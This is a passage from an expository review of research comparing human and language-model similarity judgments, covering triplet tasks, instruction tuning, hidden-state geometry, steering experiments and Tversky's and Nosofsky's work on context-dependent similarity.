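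The human map came from odd-one-out choices and the models' maps from anchored ones, so the researchers checked whether the fitting method could cause differences between the maps. They fitted both SPoSE and the crowd kernel to the same set of human anchored judgments on 77 concepts, and the two resulting maps matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). This rules out the algorithm as a major cause of the differences, though the use of pictures in one case and words in the other could still contribute.

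#### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests instead of continuing a text, was the strongest predictor in a regression that included all the model properties. It added about 0.13 to R². The table compares some models before and after this training.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
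| Gemma 3 4B | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.369 | 0.433 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.092 | 0.085 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.175 | 0.103 |

Studdiford and colleagues conclude that this training brings models' representations closer to human ones, but it may instead make the models better at answering the question. Before tuning, Qwen2.5 7B scored about as low as the weakest models, although it had already learned from a vast amount of text. Perhaps it often did not treat the prompt as a choice between two objects. Ku and colleagues point out that, in general, a poor answer may reflect a query's wording or the evaluation method rather than a lack of ability.

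A few models are available at several stages of training. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.299 before tuning, 0.392 after training on example replies, 0.406 after training on preferences between replies, and 0.414 after a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The 7B version rose from 0.179 to 0.357 before the final stage, then fell to 0.241 after it. With so few models, it is unclear whether the final stage tends to raise or lower scores.

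#### Width, size and images

Larger models generally matched people better. R² correlated at 0.45 with the number of parameters, 0.41 with the number of layers and 0.33 with the amount of training text. It correlated more strongly, at 0.54, with model width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each word. In the full regression, width still predicted R² but the number of parameters did not. The maximum length of text a model can process also predicted R², although the triplet questions were very short.

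Width and size are hard to separate because wider models usually have more parameters. The data may also contain errors. The paper gives the width of Gemma 3 270M as 2,048, but with a vocabulary of about 262,000 word pieces, the word vectors alone would need 537 million parameters, about twice as many as the whole model has. The study is also correlational, as Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not train models that differed only in width.

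Training on images made no difference when Studdiford and colleagues considered it alone. In the full regression it lowered R² by about 0.10, but the effect was barely statistically significant and was based on only a few multimodal models. This does not contradict the advantage Du and colleagues found for multimodal models, because Studdiford and colleagues gave every model only the names of the objects, so models trained on images could not use the colours and shapes in the photographs.

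#### Other concepts

The researchers repeated the study with 213 emotion words, such as "dread", "love" and "alienation". Instruction tuning again had a strong effect, with a coefficient of 0.235 compared with 0.135 for objects, and width correlated with R² at 0.56. It is therefore unlikely that both sets of results come from something peculiar to the THINGS photographs.

Models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food. They also did better on concrete words and on typical members of a category, and worse on words with several meanings. The last result may again arise because people saw pictures while models were given words. A person who sees a photograph of a bow knows that it is a knot with two loops, but a model given the word "bow" might treat it as the weapon used in archery.

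To check whether the selection of concepts affected the results, the researchers collected 1.2 million answers on all 1,854 objects from the best model and from one of the weakest. When they took the 128 concepts from the larger maps built from these answers, the best model's score did not change significantly, and the weak model's changed only slightly.

### A strong model that scores lower

Models with higher scores on general tests of ability tended to have a higher R². The correlation was 0.74 for BIG-Bench Hard (a set of varied reasoning tasks), 0.68 for a test of following instructions, and 0.36 for a test of reasoning about long stories.

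The pattern did not hold for a much stronger model. Studdiford and colleagues included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to estimate how high R² could go, because its reported score on BIG-Bench Hard was 90.9. Several open models with much lower scores on that test matched the human map better than it did. FastText also did notably well, although it is far smaller than any of the language models and cannot answer questions. It assigns each word a fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that tend to appear near it.

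R² therefore measures how closely a model agrees with the average of many people's quick choices about photographs, not how much the model knows. A model with more knowledge has more possible reasons to call two things similar, and the question doesn't indicate which reason people will favour. For example, a hatchet's handle and a guitar's neck are both wooden, but most people would presumably group the hatchet with a chainsaw.

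The FastText result also suggests that much of the human map consists of broad groups, such as animals, foods and clothes, that can be learned from the contexts in which words appear. This fits GPT-3's high score on tools and reptiles. FastText may still not agree closely with people, since other text-based embeddings predicted individual THINGS choices much less well than the human map did.

The comparison is also uneven because FastText's map comes directly from its vectors, while the language models' maps are estimated from a limited number of replies. A very consistent model could even be at a disadvantage, since inconsistent answers help show how much two distances differ. Nobody has shown that this explains GPT-5.4's result, but asking each question several times, in different words and orders, would help test this.

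OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4's result gives no reason to assume that greater capability will make their maps more human-like. R² is more useful for comparing closely related models that answer the same questions in the same way. Even then, a higher score can reflect either more human-like concepts or better compliance with the instructions.

### When ratings agree more than similarities do

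Models and people can also agree on individual answers while the structure those answers form differs. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, studied this with ratings instead of triplets. They wrote or collected 240 sentences, including idioms, jokes, sarcastic remarks and slang. Half were altered versions that lacked the key feature, such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". Several language models and 211 students rated sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning.

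The researchers averaged the ratings for each type of sentence and correlated the models' averages with the human ones across the 40 questions. They also calculated distances between sentences from the 40 ratings and used RSA to compare the models' distances with the human ones. The table gives the overall results when the models received the same instructions as the students.

| Model | Ratings | Similarity structure |
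|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 | 0.49 |

For three of the four models, the ratings agreed more than the similarity structures did. Llama was the exception, but with stricter instructions it showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.30 for ratings and 0.19 for structure.

Such a gap can arise even if people and models do not differ deeply in how they interpret language. Some questions will get low ratings for nearly every sentence and others high ones, so a rater who recognises only this will already agree with people on the averages. This shared pattern largely cancels out in the distances between sentences, which depend on how the ratings differ from one sentence to another. Averaging over many sentences also removes noise from the ratings, while the distances keep that noise because they come from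 single sentences.

The human baseline is uncertain too. Bollepally and colleagues report how closely two halves of the human participants agreed on similarity structure, but they give the range as 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. If the lower range is correct, GPT-4's similarity structure was close to the human level for some types of sentence. They describe the results as differences in underlying representations, but both measures come from the models' answers, not from their hidden states.

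They also compared three generations of Google's Gemma models, with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters, and found no consistent effect of size. The newest, Gemma 4 31B, matched the human structure better than Gemma 3 27B for sarcasm (0.71 against 0.59) and slang (0.69 against 0.43). But for emotional sentences, agreement with the human structure fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the three models. Because the models differ in training as well as size, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

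## Whether a model's answers reveal its internal geometry

Psychologists who build a map of concepts from a person's answers have almost nothing to check it against. People also get tired and remember earlier questions. With a language model whose weights are public, researchers can ask a million questions, each from the same starting state, and check the map built from the answers against the model's hidden states.

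If answers reveal the geometry of open models, researchers might use questions alone to study closed models, whose hidden states are private.

Schiekiera and colleagues made the comparison in eight open, instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-4. They used 5,000 common English nouns and collected more than 17.5 million trials.

### Turning answers into a similarity matrix

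Each model did two tasks. In the forced-choice task, it received one noun, the cue, and picked the two most similar or closely related words from a list of 16. In the free-association task, it received only the cue and generated five words.

The forced-choice task is related to the triplet task. A model that picks "cat" and "leash" for "dog" ranks both above the 14 other candidates, which gives 28 comparisons anchored on "dog". Schiekiera and colleagues did not fit an ordinal embedding to these comparisons and leave triplets to future work.

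For each cue, a computer shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and divided them into 313 lists, so each of them appeared with that cue exactly once. This made about 1.57 million forced-choice trials per model. The models followed the required format 85 percent of the time at first and 96 percent after repeated prompting. The answers were then converted into a similarity matrix in three steps.

1. Make a table with a row for each cue and a column for each response, and count how often the model gave each response to each cue.
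2. Reweight the counts so that responses the model gives to almost every cue matter less. The weight is the logarithm of how much more often a response follows this cue than its overall frequency would predict, with negative values set to zero.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between every two rows.

In the forced-choice task, the weight in step 2 is roughly the natural logarithm of 5,000/*c*, where *c* is the number of cues for which the model picked that word. A word picked for 50 cues gets a weight of 4.6, and one picked for 2,500 cues gets 0.7.

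Two cues count as similar if the model picks the same items to go with both. "Dog" and "wolf" could end up close together even if the model never picked one for the other. A triplet map, by contrast, is fitted to the comparisons themselves.

### Reading the hidden states

A word has no single hidden state, because the numbers depend on the layer and on the surrounding text. Schiekiera and colleagues read each noun at every layer in four contexts:

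- 50 sentences from the web that contained the noun, with the hidden states averaged;
- the question "What is the meaning of the word…?";
- the forced-choice instructions, without the list of candidates;
- the free-association instructions.

Before calculating cosine similarities, the researchers centred the hidden states by subtracting their average over the vocabulary. Hidden states tend to point in nearly the same direction, which makes all words look alike. Suppose two words have the hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, because the large first component they share outweighs the difference in the second. If the average over the vocabulary is (10, 0), centring leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the similarity becomes −1.

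The researchers then used RSA to correlate the hidden-state similarities with those from the answers, across 500,000 random pairs of nouns. They did the same with similarities from FastText, from BERT (an older language model), and from the cross-model consensus, which is the average of the hidden-state similarities in the other seven models. The table gives the mean correlations over all models, layers and contexts.

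| Source of similarities | Correlation with the model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| Cross-model consensus | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

A model's forced choices carry information about its hidden states but are far from a full description of them. The paper reports that forced choice achieves about 58 percent of the consensus correlation. It explains only about a third as much variance (*r*² of 0.18 against 0.55).

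The match was also loose for close neighbours. On average, only one of a word's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states was among its five nearest in the forced-choice matrix. For the consensus, the overlap was about half.

Free association probably did worse because it produced less usable information. A model gave only about 22 different words on average in 126 attempts at each cue, so two cues often had few responses in common. The forced-choice table has about 610 usable picks per cue, all from the same 5,000 words. The free-association matrix matched the hidden states better after the researchers compressed its table into fewer dimensions, which supports this explanation. Free association was also almost as good as forced choice at finding a word's five nearest neighbours, so it seems to be weak mainly for words that are further apart.

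### The effect of layer and context

The mean correlation between forced choice and hidden states was 0.35 when the hidden states were averaged over web sentences, and between 0.43 and 0.46 with the other three contexts, which draw attention to the word itself. The best layers were about 72 percent of the way through the network for the web sentences and about 30 percent for the other three contexts. Web sentences can bring in different topics and senses of a word, as with a dog show and a hot dog stand, and averaging mixes them together.

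The effect was largest for Qwen2.5 7B. Its forced choices correlated with its hidden states at 0.08 when the researchers used web sentences, but at more than 0.4 in each of the other contexts. The researchers used the same answers in each comparison, so the difference came entirely from how they read the hidden states. Qwen's geometry in web sentences also had little in common with that of the other models, so it would be wrong to attribute the low correlation to the answers.

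### Shared and specific structure

All eight models learned from large amounts of text, so they may organize nouns in much the same way. A model's answers could then match its hidden states without revealing anything particular to that model. To test this, Schiekiera and colleagues trained a regression to predict a model's hidden-state similarities from FastText, BERT and the consensus, then checked how much adding the model's own answers improved the predictions. They fitted the regression on 80 percent of the nouns and tested it on pairs of the remaining nouns.

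Forced-choice answers raised the share of variance explained by 0.022 on average, and free association raised it by 0.002. The overall means in the paper show a smaller gain of 0.018, from 0.569 without the answers to 0.587 with both kinds, and rounding is too small to explain the mismatch. The gains listed for individual models, from 0.001 for Phi-4 to 0.059 for Gemma 2, do average 0.022, so the overall means may cover a different selection of layers. Either way, the answers add about two percentage points.

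Most of what a model's answers reveal about its geometry is therefore common to all these models, and a small part is specific to the model. A researcher could estimate the geometry of a similar closed model better by averaging the hidden states of several open models than by asking the closed model 1.5 million questions. However, the closed model's answers could give weak evidence of how it differs from the others, which the average could not.

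The consensus has an advantage in this comparison because it comes from hidden states that the researchers read in the same contexts and centred in the same way. Some of the agreement between models may come from this shared procedure. The consensus correlation also varied with context, from about 0.8 for the three contexts that focus on the word to 0.57 for web sentences.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* provides further evidence of a shared structure. It compared the geometries of 67 language models on the THINGS concepts, using a task in which the model reads a definition and supplies the word. Models that named more than 70 percent of the concepts correctly had similar geometries, while those below 50 percent differed from the more accurate models and from each other.

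### Stated and computed choices on word triplets

In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) took 2,539 anchored word triplets from an existing dataset in which at least 17 people had judged each triplet. They calculated how often a model's choice matched the majority choice.

They computed choices for 32 models by checking which of the two words had the higher cosine similarity to the anchor, and reported the best layer for each model. They also asked the 15 instruction-tuned models to reply in words. The table shows some results for those models. Guessing would score 0.50, and an individual person matches the majority at a rate of 0.82.

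| Model | Computed choices | Stated choices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Choices computed from the models' representations were nearly as good in the smallest models as in the largest, but the choices models stated in their replies improved greatly with size. The smallest Qwen model represented the words in a way that separated them much as people do, yet its replies were no better than guesses. Only 4 percent of those replies were invalid, so formatting errors explain little of the gap.

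A likely reason for the gap is that the researcher does the comparing when a choice is computed. To state a choice, the model itself has to keep three words apart, compare them and produce the right one. Linhardt and colleagues conclude that small models may contain more knowledge than their replies show. The computed scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best layer using the same triplets, but this could not produce a 36-point gap.

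Stated choices also depend on details unrelated to concepts. Most models scored close to zero with the short question given to the human participants, because their replies did not fit the scoring rules. They needed extra instructions telling them to answer with exactly one word. Even with those instructions, the four OpenELM models almost never gave a valid reply, although their computed choices scored between 0.77 and 0.81. The order of the two options made a large difference only for the smaller Qwen models.

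The study also bears on whether instruction tuning changes a model's concepts or only its ability to answer, which the results for 77 open models left unsettled. Tuning raised the computed score from 0.66 to 0.80 for the smallest Qwen model and from 0.59 to 0.78 for Minitron 4B, which suggests that the representations themselves changed. However, the researchers gave the original models the word alone and gave the tuned models the word inside a chat message. This difference could account for some of the gain, especially for Qwen, whose hidden states depended strongly on context in the other study. For the Llama and OpenELM models, tuning changed the computed score by at most 0.02.

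Linhardt and colleagues suggest that a model's replies may match human choices at most about as well as its representations do. They also report an exception among two models that DeepSeek trained to reason in writing before answering. The larger scored 0.80 on its stated choices but only 0.71 on those computed from its representations. A model that reasons in writing can use facts about the words that are not reflected in the distances between the words' hidden states.

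#### Equal scores can conceal different choices

Both scores compare a model with people, so they do not show how often the model's stated and computed choices agree with each other. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.79 on both. Its two sets of choices would be identical if they contained the same mistakes, would agree on about 67 percent of the triplets if the mistakes were unrelated, and would agree on 58 percent if the mistakes never fell on the same triplet.

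The published examples weakly suggest that the models' representations and replies go wrong on different triplets. The paper lists ten triplets on which the representations of all the tuned models contradicted a clear human majority, and ten on which nearly all the models' replies did. The two lists share no triplets, but they are far too short to be conclusive.

Some of the original models' shared mistakes follow a pattern. People matched "cat" with "meow" and "dryer" with "lint", while the models' representations placed "cat" closer to "rat" and "dryer" closer to "dishwasher". People seem to have matched the words by association, while the representations seem to group them by type. The question was which word was closer in meaning, and it did not specify whether association or type counted.

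The difference between the two options' distances from the anchor in a model's representations was also a weak predictor of how much people agreed on a triplet. The correlation was below 0.4 for every model, so a model's geometry can match the majority's choices without showing which of them were close calls.

### Concepts from definitions

The hidden state of an ambiguous word such as "bat" may mix its meanings. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* avoids this with a definition task. The prompt gives LLaMA3-70B several examples of a definition followed by an arrow and the right word, then a new definition and an arrow. The researchers extract the hidden state at the last arrow from the second-to-last layer, just before the model produces the word.

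Adding examples changed the geometry at first. The similarity matrix from one example correlated at 0.80 with the matrix from 120 examples, and the correlation rose to 0.97 with 24 examples. As the geometry stabilized, the share of concepts the model named correctly rose from 80 to 89 percent.

The researchers used these hidden states to compute odd-one-out choices for more than 450,000 THINGS triplets. The choices matched people's 52.4 percent of the time, a little over halfway from chance to the noise ceiling of 67.7 percent. FastText reached 43.5 percent. Sense vectors, which combine word vectors with a database of word meanings to give each meaning its own list of numbers, reached 49.7 percent. They closed about 70 percent of the gap between FastText and LLaMA3-70B, so much of the larger model's advantage may come from identifying which meaning of a word is intended.

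The researchers did not ask LLaMA3-70B to state its choices on these triplets, so the study does not show whether its answers would follow the same geometry. They caution that language models do not necessarily use these representations when producing ordinary text. A definition followed by an arrow is an unusual prompt, and the well-organized geometry it elicits may have little effect on how the model answers a question about three objects.

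### What a causal test would require

All these results are correlations. A model's answers could match the geometry of its hidden states because the answers depend on that geometry, or because both reflect the same regularities in the training text while the answers come from some other part of the network. Schiekiera and colleagues propose testing this by altering or removing particular activations and checking whether the similarity structure in the answers changes as predicted.

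Suppose a model's hidden states have one direction for kind, which separates manufactured objects from plants, and another for size. The numbers below are invented.

| Object | Kind | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 2 | 2 |
| Marble | 2 | 0 |
| Pumpkin | −2 | 2 |

With the basketball as the anchor, the squared distance is 4 to the marble and 16 to the pumpkin, so the geometry predicts that the model will choose the marble. Now remove the kind direction while the model processes the question. If *h* is a hidden state and *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

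*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*.

Removing the kind direction sets the kind column to zero for all three objects. The squared distance to the marble is still 4, but the distance to the pumpkin is now 0, so the model should switch its answer to the pumpkin. If a beach ball, which is also manufactured, replaces the pumpkin, removing the kind direction should not change the answer.

In a convincing test, researchers would make such predictions for thousands of triplets before the intervention, then collect new answers and rebuild the similarity matrix. They would also remove random directions that carry as much of the variation between words, because any large disturbance may change answers. Finally, they would check that the model still follows instructions and answers unrelated questions properly.

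Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, did part of this. They tried to make three models judge 46 round objects by kind or by size, collected 2,500 anchored answers for each method, and fitted a two-dimensional map to each set. Besides giving instructions in words, they altered the hidden states in three ways:

- They copied in a hidden state from a prompt that contained solved examples of the task.
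- They added the average difference between the hidden states for two contrasting sets of examples.
- In Gemma 2 9B, they used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few active features.

The interventions produced fewer correct answers than the instructions did. When the aim was to judge by kind, the maps from instructed models correlated with the human map at 0.76 to 0.82, and the maps from altered models at 0.26 to 0.66. With a neutral question and no intervention, the correlations were 0.71 to 0.79. Altering the hidden states therefore seems to have made the answers match the human map less well. The comparison is not exact, because the neutral question included a written instruction that the altered models' prompts apparently lacked, which could explain part of the drop.

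Studdiford and colleagues warn that methods with little control over a model may be finding components with no causal role in its behaviour. The experiment cannot settle this because its maps came only from the model's answers. The researchers did not test whether the answers changed as the altered hidden-state geometry would predict.

A failed intervention may also mean that the researchers chose a poor direction. Many methods calculate the direction by averaging the differences between pairs of hidden states. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that this average works more reliably as a steering vector when the individual differences point the same way. If they point in many directions, the average may represent none of them well, even if each one affects the model's output. A success would be easier to interpret. If removing one direction changed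 only the answers to the predicted triplets, and removing random directions did not have this effect, the match between answers and geometry would be hard to dismiss as a coincidence.

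## How context and instructions change similarity judgments

Every map described so far gives each pair of items a single distance, and the recovery theorems assume that such a distance exists. The philosopher Nelson Goodman rejected that assumption in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). He argued that things are similar only in some respect, and that the respects people use, and the importance they give to each, change quickly with the situation. In his example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may notice the shape, colour or make of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and a passenger about their destination, so the pilot can find two bags alike that the passenger finds quite different.

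Maps can still be useful despite Goodman's point. If most people choose the same respects when nobody tells them what to compare, their answers could fit one set of distances fairly well. Experiments can test whether they do.

### Tversky's evidence against fixed distances

The distance from *a* to *b* is the same as the distance from *b* to *a*. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that similarity judgments can break this rule. He gave 69 students 21 pairs of countries and asked whether they would rather say "*a* is similar to *b*" or "*b* is similar to *a*." Of the 69, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to China" to "China is similar to North Korea." Two other groups of 77 students rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the countries in the opposite order for the second group. On average, students gave higher ratings when the question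 compared the less prominent country to the more prominent one.

The effect also appeared in a task without ratings, where 32 people saw two letters flash on a noisy screen and reported whether they were the same. They mistook different letters for the same one in 17.1 percent of trials when the fixed comparison letter contained all the strokes of the other letter, as E contains F, and in 12.4 percent when the roles were reversed.

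Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features instead of positions in a space. In his contrast model, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

*S*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(shared features) − α*f*(features of *a* only) − β*f*(features of *b* only),

where *f* measures how prominent a set of features is. If people concentrate on the thing they are describing, α is larger than β. Suppose the shared features of North Korea and China count for 4, North Korea's own for 2 and China's own for 8, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 1 − 2 = 1, but the similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 4 − 0.5 = −0.5.

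Anchored triplets could detect such an asymmetry, because a question with China as the anchor compares North Korea to China, and one with North Korea as the anchor does the reverse. But a map fitted to both answers has only one distance for the pair. Odd-one-out questions have no direction, so they can't detect the asymmetry. Tversky thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many situations.

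Tversky also found that people may choose the same pair whether they are asked which of two pairs is more similar or which is more different. When 30 students chose the more similar of two pairs of countries, 67 percent chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When 30 others chose the more *different* pair, 70 percent also chose the two Germanys. The students knew much more about the Germanys, so they could list more shared features and more differences. Tversky concluded that people give shared features more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. Asking for the odd one out may therefore produce different answers from asking for the most similar pair, although researchers usually treat them as the same question.

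### How the other options affect a choice

Tversky also tested whether the similarity of two things depends on the other options. Two groups of 35 students chose the country most similar to Austria. Both groups could choose Sweden or Hungary, but the third option was Poland for one group and Norway for the other.

| Option | With Poland | With Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 49% | 14% |
| Hungary | 36% | 60% |
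| Poland | 15% | – |
| Norway | – | 26% |

In Tversky's explanation, people sort the countries into groups and then give more weight to the features that define those groups. When Poland is an option, it forms a communist pair with Hungary, which leaves Austria with Sweden. When Norway replaces Poland, it forms a Nordic pair with Sweden, which leaves Austria with Hungary. Across 20 such sets, changing the third option moved choices in the predicted direction by an average of 9 percentage points.

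*Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) describes a simpler explanation, called substitution. People who find Austria most like a Nordic country can choose only Sweden in the first set but Sweden or Norway in the second, so Sweden gets fewer votes even if nobody's view of Austria changes. This could account for most of the shift in the table. If everyone's ranking of the countries were fixed, Hungary could get at most 51 percent in the second set, because 49 percent of students had ranked Sweden above it. It got 60 percent, which is 9 points, or about three students, above that limit.

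Evers and Lakens repeated the experiments with larger samples and a preregistered plan. They also asked participants to rank all three options, then checked only whether Sweden ranked above Hungary, so Norway could not draw choices away from either country. For the countries, the ordinary choices shifted by 7.8 points among Dutch students and 4.4 points among American online workers. The rankings shifted by −1.2 and 1.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero. A similar experiment with drawings of faces found no effect in Dutch students but a shift of 17.5 points in the rankings of American workers. Across all four studies, the effect in the rankings was small and not statistically significant. *Diagnosticity* proposes a model in which Tversky's effect appears only under certain conditions and can even reverse, which might explain some of the inconsistency.

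Changing the third item in a triplet can change which two items people group together, even if all the similarities stay the same. For example, people group tomato with milk in one triplet and with lipstick in another, as a fixed map of similarities predicts. Better evidence that context changes similarity would be a different answer for the same three items when something outside the triplet changes.

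### Reweighting the dimensions

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky defended distances in 1986 by letting the situation stretch or shrink the map. Each item keeps its position, but people pay more attention to some dimensions than to others. If *x*ᵢₘ is the position of item *i* on dimension *m*, the distance between *i* and *j* is

*d*(*i*, *j*) = *c* · √(Σ *w*ₘ(*x*ᵢₘ − *x*ⱼₘ)²).

The weights *w*ₘ are zero or more and add up to 1. The constant *c* is sensitivity, meaning how finely a person distinguishes the items. Nosofsky and Johansen attribute changes in similarity to both attention and sensitivity. Sensitivity multiplies every distance by the same amount, so only the weights can change which of two items is closer to a third.

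Here are invented positions for three objects, one dimension for the kind of thing and one for the place where people find it.

| Object | Kind | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Chick | 0 | 0 |
| Parrot | 1 | 4 |
| Tractor | 5 | 1 |

With a weight of 0.5 on each dimension and *c* = 1, the squared distance from the chick is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 16 = 8.5 for the parrot and 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 1 = 13 for the tractor, so the parrot is closer. If the weight on kind falls to 0.2 and the weight on place rises to 0.8, the squared distances become 13 for the parrot and 5.8 for the tractor. The choice switches from the parrot to the tractor when the weight on kind drops below about 0.38.

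The idea is useful only if one set of positions works in several situations. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky mapped 16 stimuli from the errors people made in telling them apart. With suitable weights, the same map accurately predicted how people sorted the stimuli in four categorization tasks.

Reweighting can be tested because it rules out some judgments. If one option is closer to the anchor on every dimension, no set of weights can make the other option closer. The formula is also symmetric, so it can reproduce Tversky's asymmetries only if the weights or the sensitivity depend on which item people treat as the reference.

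### A picture that supplies the context

Born and colleagues built a version of this idea for image models, using the ImageNet-HSJ triplets. Each triplet combines the two pictures a person chose as most like a central picture with one the person passed over. The central picture serves as the context. For example, one triplet is a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model that ignores the context leaves out the dog, since the other two are vehicles. But when the central picture is a deer, the human answer is to leave out the canoe.

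The model works as follows.

1. An image model such as DINOv2 turns each of the four pictures into a list of 768 numbers.
2. A linear transformation, the same for every context, adjusts the lists for the three triplet pictures and scales them to length 1.
3. A single network layer turns the list for the context picture into a table of numbers, *B*, with 16 or 32 rows.
4. The similarity of two adjusted pictures *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ is (*Bxᵢ*) · (*Bxⱼ*). The picture outside the most similar pair is the odd one out.

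Different context pictures produce different tables, so two pictures can be similar in one context and dissimilar in another. Nosofsky's weights stretch a fixed set of dimensions, whereas *B* can stretch any direction in the space. Born and colleagues note that people, unlike *B*, seem able to direct attention only to certain dimensions.

The main baseline is a context-insensitive model trained on the same human answers but without steps 3 and 4. It uses the ordinary similarity of the adjusted pictures instead. The table gives odd-one-out accuracy in percent on about 126,000 held-out triplets.

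| Model | Without context | With context | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 59.0 | 65.7 | 6.7 | 11% |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 59.8 | 68.7 | 8.9 | 15% |
| SigLIP | 58.2 | 68.2 | 10.0 | 17% |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 59.5 | 68.5 | 9.0 | 15% |
| ViT-B | 46.0 | 53.9 | 7.9 | 17% |
| ViT-B with AligNet | 58.5 | 67.2 | 8.7 | 15% |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 15%" is therefore relative, equal to about 9 percentage points. Two of the models in the table gained slightly more than 15%. A separate statistical analysis in the paper gives slightly different gains for three of the six models, but all of them lie between 7.9 and 9.2 points.

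The gains are large and consistent, but they may not show that context changed how similar the pictures looked to each other. Participants picked the two pictures most like the central one, so the "odd one out" is always a picture they considered less like the central one. A model could find it by comparing each picture only with the central one. Suppose *B* has a single row containing the central picture's list of numbers. The similarity of a pair is then the product of the two pictures' similarities to the central one. If the three pictures' similarities to it are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the products are 0.56, 0.16 and 0.14, and the model picks the third picture as the odd one out. The layer that produces *B* can learn this rule. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the way they built the triplets may itself have introduced regularities. A stronger test would show people three pictures with a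 fourth as background and ask them directly which of the three is the odd one out.

### Telling people what to compare

A more direct way to change the context is to name the respect. Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, did this with 190 THINGS objects from 25 categories. They asked different groups of students to pick the two most similar of three objects in one of three ways:

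- perceptual similarity, or which two look most alike in size, colour and shape;
- conceptual similarity, or which two are most alike in what people use them for and how they interact with them;
- contextual similarity, or which two someone would be most likely to find together in the real world.

Three of the six groups saw photographs and three read names. In one worked example for contextual similarity, the instructions said that the chick goes with the tractor rather than the parrot because both could be on a farm, and warned students not to be distracted by the chick and the parrot both being birds.

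Of 695 students, 628 passed enough attention checks to be included in the analysis. For each group, Kim and colleagues built a matrix from how often students chose two objects together when both appeared. For each instruction, the matrices from photographs and from names were strongly correlated and sat close together on a map of all six matrices. The instruction therefore affected students' judgments more than whether they saw photographs or names.

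The matrices are noisy because each of the 17,955 pairs of the 190 objects appeared only about three to five times per group. Every group was told which respect to use, so the experiment can't show which kind of similarity people use when they choose for themselves. The worked examples and practice feedback taught students how to answer, so the results test whether people can switch between respects rather than how often they do.

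The three kinds of similarity also overlap. Things found in the same place, like a toothbrush and toothpaste, often have related uses. Kim and colleagues compared the matrices with electrical brain activity in 46 people from an earlier study and 19 new participants, who had looked at photographs of the objects without judging them. The perceptual matrix for photographs began to predict differences in activity about 108 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and the conceptual one after 160 to 184 milliseconds. The contextual matrices also predicted brain activity, but added almost nothing once the researchers took the conceptual ones into account.

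### Telling language models what to compare

Language models can take the same kind of instruction. In a steering experiment with 46 round objects, Studdiford and colleagues told three models to judge similarity by kind or by size, or asked them a neutral question. The objects were 25 artifacts and 21 fruits and vegetables, with sizes balanced across the two groups, so an object's kind is little help in predicting its size.

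The table shows the correlation between each model's map and the maps from people who judged by kind or by size. The value before the arrow is for the neutral question, and the value after it is for the question that specified kind or size.

| Model | Human kind map | Human size map |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.55 → 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.57 → 0.34 |

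When the prompt didn't say how to compare the objects, all three models judged mainly by kind. Telling them to judge by size brought only the largest model's judgments closer to those of people who judged by size, and moved Qwen's further away. Adding solved examples to the prompt gave even lower correlations with the human size map, between 0.14 and 0.44. Yet some of the steering methods reached human-level accuracy when Studdiford and colleagues compared the models' answers with the objects' actual kinds and diameters.

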